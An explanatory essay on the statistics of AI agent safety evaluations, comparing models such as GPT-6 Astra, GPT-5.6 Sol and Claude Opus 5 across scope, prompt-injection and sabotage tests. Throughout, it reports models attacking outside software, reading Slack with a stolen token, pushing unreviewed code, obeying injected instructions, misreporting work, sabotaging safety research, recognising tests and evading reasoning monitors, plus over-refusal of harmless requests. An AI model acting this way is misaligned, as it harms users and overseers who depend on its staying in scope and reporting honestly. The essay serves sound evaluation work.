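Low completion doesn't always explain high compliance. On this benchmark, 276 of the 296 runs with a violation also failed to complete the task, so an evaluator has to look at what happened in the unfinished runs.

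In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests with neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs with harmful requests, while the other models did so in 21% to 33%. It also made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls at similar rates, from 11% to 24%, so Cartagena and Teixeira concluded that Claude's advantage came mainly from avoiding tools. But because these requests were for forbidden data, making no call was often the right response, and the comparison excludes the runs in which a model declined that way. Measuring how often each model completed legitimate requests would show whether it was being careful or just inactive.

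OpenAI's tests of biology questions also measure overcaution. Astra and GPT-6 Sol, another model that OpenAI released in September, both responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous requests. But GPT-6 Sol was overcautious on 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 2.2% for Astra, so it turns away more legitimate users.

### Two tests of staying within scope

At Astra's launch, OpenAI cited the honeypot test as evidence that the model stays within the scope of its task. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra did worse than Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated test. It completed an attack on software outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

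| | OpenAI's honeypot test | The Institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Very difficult hacking problems from ExploitGym | Simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed |
| Target outside the task | Planted services close to the assigned target | Open-source software belonging to outsiders |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | Cyber classifiers off |
| What counts as a violation | A substantial attack on the planted service | A completed attack on the outside software |
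| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 29.2% |

OpenAI has published three figures for Sol on the honeypot test: 48.2% in the launch announcement, 55.4% in the system card and 59.6% on a slightly updated version. Astra's rate was zero each time, so these differences don't affect which model did better.

Scoring explains the reversal better than safeguards do, since both evaluators switched off protections that would normally block attacks. Sol's 6.3% in the Institute's test counts only completed attacks, which took many steps, including deceiving people who reviewed the software. A less capable model might try and fail, so that figure may understate how often Sol attempted an attack. But the Institute also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than Sol did. In OpenAI's test, counting only successes would have made little difference,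 since Sol succeeded in 53.0% of all runs on the updated version.

The biggest difference may be the kind of temptation. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, and stealing an answer from a planted service closely resembles cheating. Astra may have treated attacking an outsider's software as a different kind of act, although both are outside the task. This is only a guess, but it would explain how a model could learn to avoid one and not the other. Astra was also much more likely than Sol to state that the Institute's simulation was fake, which may have raised its rate.

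The score also depends on what the evaluator counts as permission. Astra often asked whether it could go ahead and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An evaluator who accepted the reply as permission would record fewer violations for Astra, though a user who had stepped away from the computer would probably not consider it permission.

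Other tests give different rates again. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Sol broke the rules of simulated hacking tasks in 12.6% of runs, close to the 11.4% for GPT-5.5. The Institute (AISI) reviewed its own evaluation runs after the live-internet attacks in July and found that Sol had gone beyond its limits in one of 35 runs (2.9%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 15%). "Stays within scope" evidently covers several kinds of behaviour, and a score of zero on one doesn't imply a score of zero on the others.

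In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to the kind of behaviour the Institute found. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in OpenAI's internal tests.

### Making a saturated test informative again

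Harder held-out tasks can make agents fail again, but newer models may soon pass those too. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing hacking ability, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, a change that took place within two generations of models.

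A perfect result on 12 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. The test was also somewhat easier than AISI had intended, because a network misconfiguration gave the model better access at the start, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Severity grades can show differences in safety between agents without any new tasks. In OpenAI's replays of internal coding work, neither Astra nor Sol received a flag at level 4, the highest, so they would look equally safe if only those flags were counted. At level 3, Astra had fewer than half as many flags as Sol. At levels 1 and 2, Astra had flags in 13.62% of tasks and Sol in 19.46%. These lower levels give thousands of flags to compare, but minor faults may not predict serious ones. Categories matter as well, because Astra searched for credentials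 more often than Sol despite having fewer flags in total.

Recording how far an agent went helps in the same way. In another of OpenAI's tests, the agent can come across a message board with instructions to do something improper, such as disclosing private information. OpenAI sensibly counted only the runs in which the model found the board, since the other runs can't show whether it would have resisted. Astra tried to communicate on the board in 27% of the counted runs and GPT-6 Sol in 26%. Astra never followed the instructions, but GPT-6 Sol did in 11%. GPT-6 Luna, a third model from the same family, did neither, but it found the board in only 76% of all its runs, compared with at least 96% for the others.

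Longer sessions also magnify small differences. If attacks succeed independently, an agent that resists 96.23% of attacks has a 44% chance of failing at least once in 15 attacks, compared with 3% for an agent that resists 99.79%. After 200 attacks, the less resistant agent would almost certainly have failed, and so would an even weaker one, so a test of that length could not distinguish between them. The best session length therefore depends on the agents being compared.

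### Using a saturated test to catch regressions

A test that no longer separates good agents from one another can still show that a new version has become worse, because any failure on an old, easy test is unexpected. OpenAI, for example, checks new models against jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds of testing.

The 3/n rule also gives the sensitivity of such a check. If a new version has a violation rate of 0.3%, 1,000 independent sessions have a 95% chance of containing at least one violation. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is only 63%. A violation doesn't prove that the new version is worse, because the old one may have had a small rate too. An unchanged agent with a rate of 0.05% would commit at least one violation in 39% of such tests. After a violation, the evaluator should run both versions more times with the same tasks, tools and grader.

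A regression check can only find failures that its tasks provoke. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol both scored 99.8% on OpenAI's synthetic tests of cybersecurity safety for agents, but on the production-chat test, the score fell from 98.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.7% for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI calls the regressions on that test modest, but the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.7% to 4.3%, a factor of about 2.5. Both results may be accurate, because chatting and using tools are different kinds of work. A developer who ran only the agent tests would have missed the change.

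## Choosing and reading a baseline

A coding agent that deletes files outside its task in 60 of every 100,000 sessions may be doing well or badly, depending on the baseline. Suppose the agent has just had safety training and completes 65% of its tasks, with one task per session. The table uses invented figures to compare it with five baselines.

| Baseline | Question | Wrong deletions per 100,000 sessions | Verdict on the new agent |
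|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before the safety training | Did the training help? | 150 | Pass |
| The previous release, which completes 95% of its tasks | Is the change an improvement? | 80 | Pass |
| An agent that does nothing | Did inaction buy the safety? | 0 | Fail |
| A person doing the same work | Is delegation safer? | 40 | Fail |
| A fixed tolerable rate | Is it safe enough? | 100 | Pass |

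Comparing an agent with the same model before training isolates the effect of the training only if the tasks, tools and grader stay the same. Any further training can change an agent, so the best baseline is a copy that had the same amount of training without the safety tasks. A comparison between two releases can't replace this baseline. For example, OpenAI changed both the pre-training data and the reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra, so readers can't tell from its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol which change helped.

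Comparing a model with the previous release helps users decide whether to upgrade, but the previous release may be a weak baseline. In OpenAI's replays, Sol took serious misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, so a model could improve on Sol without being safer than GPT-5.5.

A do-nothing agent has fewer violations than any working agent, so a more useful baseline mixes inaction with the previous release. If the developer switched the old agent off at random in 32% of sessions, it would complete about 65% of tasks, as the new one does, with about 55 wrong deletions per 100,000 sessions compared with the new agent's 60. The developer could therefore have got the same benefit by making the old agent refuse work at random. The old agent also has fewer violations per 100,000 completed tasks, about 84 compared with about 92 for the new one.

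A human baseline should cover the same kinds of jobs as the agent's score and count mistakes the same way. If an office gives the agent routine jobs and keeps the delicate ones for staff, the human error rate will look too high. It will look too low if people report their own mistakes while a monitor checks every command the agent runs.

Only the fixed limit requires an accurate absolute rate. The limit should depend on how much the agent will be used and how much harm a violation does. A company that runs 200,000 sessions a year and can accept 20 wrong deletions in that time needs a rate no higher than one in 10,000. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take about 30,000 sessions without a violation.

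### Astra and Sol on 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI replayed internal coding work to compare Astra with the previous release on identical tasks. It gave each model its own system prompt, so the prompts may account for some of the difference.

Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and Sol received 73, a ratio of 0.47. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio is

exp( ln(34/73) ± 1.96 · √(1/34 + 1/73) ),

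or about 0.31 to 0.70. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 69%. If flags tended to come in groups of three, perhaps because several tasks belonged to one project, the interval would widen to about 0.23 to 0.94.

The absolute difference is 0.07 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.035 to 0.11, or about one fewer flag in every 1,400 tasks. A team running 500 such tasks a day would get a serious flag about every day and a half with Sol and every three days with Astra.

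A ratio is useful for applying a result to a setting with a different violation rate, and a difference shows how many violations the change would prevent there. If the ratio of 0.47 also held for cleanup jobs where Sol's violation rate was 5%, switching to Astra would prevent about 27 violations in 1,000 jobs. If Sol's rate were 0.01%, switching would prevent about five violations in 100,000 jobs.

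Ratios can change between settings too. In OpenAI's simulated office work, Astra's overall rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.4% and Sol's was 18.8%, a ratio of 0.18. With the written permission policy that users get by default, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%, a ratio of 0.38. GPT-5.6 Terra, another model from Sol's generation, had a rate of 5.7% with the policy, so Astra's advantage over Terra was smaller than its advantage over Sol. For leaking data, Astra's and Terra's rates were nearly equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%.

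### What pairing by task would add

The totals of 34 and 73 don't reveal how many tasks led to a flag for both models. If b tasks led to a flag only for Astra and c only for Sol, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio becomes

√( (b + c) / (34 × 73) ).

The table shows three possibilities.

| Flagged for both | Only for Sol | Only for Astra | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
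| 0 | 73 | 34 | 0.31 to 0.70 |
| 20 | 53 | 14 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| 34 | 39 | 0 | 0.36 to 0.60 |

Pairing makes the estimate more precise when the two models tend to fail on the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it needs no extra runs. Here the gain in precision would be modest, and learning which row is correct would be more useful. In the last row, Astra fixed more than half of Sol's failures and added none. In the first, it fixed all 73 but failed on 34 tasks that Sol had handled properly. Someone who had learned to work around Sol's faults would much prefer the last row.

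Evaluators need to record which results belong to the same task. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, the researchers kept 5,000 results per condition but did not link them across conditions, so they could not run a paired test. They called their evidence that two conditions were equivalent only suggestive.

### A grader that reads one model less well

Pairing can't correct for a grader that is better at catching misalignment in one model than in the other. OpenAI judged misalignment in the replays from the models' written reasoning. Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter than Sol's and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra can also control its reasoning better. When told to reason in a certain way, such as by avoiding particular words, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length.

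If the monitor catches a share s_A of Astra's violations and s_S of Sol's, and there are no false alarms, then

true ratio = 0.47 × s_S / s_A.

If the monitor caught 60% of Astra's violations and 90% of Sol's, the true ratio would be 0.70. If it caught only 42% of Astra's and still 90% of Sol's, the two models would be about equally unsafe. If instead 20 of each model's flags were false alarms, the ratio would fall to 14/53, or 0.26.

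The loss of readable reasoning probably distorts counts of deception more than counts of unauthorised actions. In one flagged case that OpenAI describes, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script so it could release unreviewed code. A monitor can see such acts in the commands themselves. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol in OpenAI's tests, although OpenAI attributes part of that result to errors by the monitors. Regrading all the replays from actions alone would show whether the ratio stays near 0.47.

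### Scores from different tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Anthropic reports that attackers had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts, while OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra. This roughly fourfold gap may not come only from the models, because the success rate against Sol, which both companies tested, was 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI used 1,810 and included attacks from April. Anthropic also tested other companies' models through their public services, which may add safeguards.

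Both companies tested Sol, so it can serve as a rough baseline for comparing their results. Opus 5's rate was 10% of Sol's, and Astra's was 31%. Opus 5 still does better than Astra on this comparison, but the comparison is valid only if the differences between the tests change every model's rate by the same proportion.

Scores from different dates have similar problems, even when they all come from one company. OpenAI warns against comparing its latest results with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. For example, its monitor now tracks 11 categories of misalignment instead of 6, so it will probably flag more faults in an unchanged model. The remedy is to run the old model again, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested Opus 5. It repeated all its evaluations on the release versions of four earlier models.

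A comparison is biased against the old agent if the evaluator built the test from that agent's failures, even when both agents run on the same test. Suppose the old and new agents each fail 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If the test consists of prompts that the old agent failed, the old agent may fail all of them and the new one only 10%. The new agent then looks ten times safer, although the two are equally safe overall.

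Several of OpenAI's comparisons have some of this bias. OpenAI notes that its fixed set of jailbreaks was designed to break earlier models, so lower scores for GPT-5.5 and Sol were to be expected. OpenAI also repeatedly revised its message-board test to draw out bad behaviour. In that test, Sol followed the improper instructions in 52% of samples, while Astra never did. If OpenAI revised the test until Sol failed often, part of that gap comes from the test's design. The replayed coding tasks don't have this problem, because OpenAI did not select them based on Sol's failures.

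### When "no significant difference" is not equal safety

OpenAI found that Astra generally did better than Sol on tests with images, and added that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". Chance could explain Astra's worse score on hate, but this doesn't show that the two models are equally safe.

Suppose an old agent commits 2 violations in 1,000 sessions and a new one commits 5. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. The difference is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes an increase of 0.8 points, which would raise the violation rate from the old agent's measured 0.2% to 1%, five times as high. Smaller tests are less likely to find significant differences, so a developer who treats a non-significant result as proof of safety has a reason to run small tests.

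A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new agent. The evaluator first chooses a margin δ, the largest increase in the violation rate that would be acceptable. The new agent passes if

(V̂_new − V̂_old) + 1.645 · SE < δ,

where SE is the standard error of the difference. This rules out an increase of δ or more with 95% confidence. In the example, the left side is about 0.73 points, so the new agent fails with any smaller margin. A small test now counts against it, because the standard error is large. If both agents had a true rate of 0.2% and the margin were 0.1 points, each would need about 25,000 sessions for the new one to have an 80% chance of passing.

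The margin for treating two rates as equivalent has to suit the size of the rates. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. Accuracy differed significantly between the languages for four of the 12 models, but by at most 4.8 points, so the researchers treated the two versions as practically equivalent. A 10-point margin is reasonable for puzzles, but with it an agent's violation rate could rise a hundredfold, from 0.1% to about 10%, and still count as equivalent.

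Evaluators should also choose the margin before they see the results, since afterwards they can pick one that the agent passes. *PRISM* (2026), a study of changes to models' internal activity, adopted a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were known, and labels that analysis exploratory. Alternatively, evaluators can report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in its study of what models can report about themselves. In the example, that margin would be 0.73 points, and readers could decide whether such an increase is acceptable.

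Unlike a non-inferiority test, an equivalence test also rejects a new agent for being much better than the baseline. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether language models can replace human annotators, shows this in a simulation. A model that was better than the humans passed the non-inferiority version 98.4% of the time and the equivalence version only 3.0% of the time. A non-inferiority test is usually the right choice for deciding whether to release an agent.

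Passing a non-inferiority test means little if the metric is saturated, because a worse agent would also have passed. In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection in a web browser, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 with the company's strongest safeguards on. Without those safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, 0.9% against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. The zero rates are good for users of the protected product, but they don't show the roughly thirtyfold difference between Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 without safeguards.

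Small losses can also add up over several releases. If each new version can pass with a violation rate 10% higher than the previous version's, eight passing releases could more than double the rate. Keeping one old version as a permanent baseline would reveal the drift.

### When people use the agent differently

The violation rate in real sessions can fall without any change in the agent. In the first section's example, cleanup jobs made up 1% of sessions and the overall violation rate was about 0.104%. Suppose that reports of deleted files make users more careful, and cleanup jobs fall to 0.2% of sessions, with new coding work taking their place. The overall rate drops to about 0.064%, a fall of 38%. If the developer released a retrained agent in the same week, readers could easily credit the training by mistake. Reweighting both periods to the same task shares removes this error, and running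 both versions of the agent on the same tasks avoids it.

The number of violations can also rise while the rate falls. If people use an agent for N tasks and its violation rate per task is V, the expected number of tasks with a violation is N · V. Astra's rate of serious flags is 0.47 times Sol's, so Astra would produce more of them than Sol once people gave it more than about 2.1 times as many tasks. This could easily happen, since people tend to find more work for a more capable agent. They may also give it longer tasks and wider permissions, which could raise the rate.

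Whether the extra use does harm overall depends on who would otherwise have done the work. Suppose the old agent did 100,000 tasks with 80 violations, and the new one does 300,000 with 120. If people used to do the additional 200,000 tasks and committed 40 violations per 100,000, total violations have fallen by a quarter, from 160 to 120. If nobody would have done those tasks, violations have risen by half, from 80 to 120. A user choosing between two agents for a given job needs the rate per task, but estimating the damage to society requires the total, including violations in the human work that the agent replaced.

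### "Most aligned model to date"

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic calls the model its "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". The baselines are Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The audit supports a claim about average behaviour in Anthropic's scenarios, as judged by Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 tends to overlook faults like its own, Opus 5's lead over it may be larger than the scores suggest. But a fault that all of Anthropic's models share, including the judge, might not show up in any of the scores.

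An average can also hide the measure a particular user cares about. Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints slightly more than Mythos 5 did, which matters a great deal if the constraint is "do not delete anything without asking". In monitored use inside the company, Opus 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5, despite its better audit score.

The UK AI Security Institute's results support the claim of improvement in one area. In one of its tests, the model takes over a session in which it has apparently begun to sabotage safety research. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.1%, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.8 and 13.6% for Mythos 5. But Opus 5 was also the best at telling simulated sessions from real ones, with 95% accuracy in one comparison, against 88% for Mythos 5 and 86% for Opus 4.8. The Institute therefore says it can't be confident that good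 results on its tests represent behaviour in real use.

A product can be less aligned than the most aligned model in it. When Anthropic's safety classifiers detect certain risky requests, they can pass the conversation from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the combined system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures, but still considers it safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable of helping someone do serious harm.

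Rankings of similar models also need caution. *SHARP* (2026) compared 11 models on 901 prompts about social harms. The overall differences were far larger than chance would produce, but most of the pairs it could not separate were neighbours in the ranking. It recommends reading the results as tiers rather than a strict order.

Astra's system card describes the model as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". A comparison with Sol can't establish OpenAI's broader claim, made at launch, that Astra is the most aligned model in the world. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, OpenAI found that Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often. However, Astra did worse than Sol in the Institute's test of attacks on outside software and searched for credentials more often in the replays.

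Critics argue that Sol is an easy baseline to beat, and they also suspect that Astra recognises the tests. Some have asked both companies to say that a model did better on their tests instead of calling it more aligned. OpenAI acknowledges that seeing no failures in a test doesn't establish reliability elsewhere. Its results support the claim that Astra commits many of the tested violations less often than Sol, but they are much weaker evidence about what Astra would do when it expected nobody to notice.

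Critics have also objected to risk assessments that rely on an earlier model's assessment. Anthropic did not produce a new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it judged the model no more capable overall than Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.8 had done better on two tests related to biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic uses a similar argument for Opus 5. It had judged the misalignment risk from Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, to be very low, and it judges the risk from Opus 5 to be very low too because Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying tendencies. The argument is reasonable if Opus 5 is no more dangerous than Fable 5 in any way that matters, but if Anthropic underestimated the risk from Fable 5, it has probably underestimated the risk from Opus 5 too.
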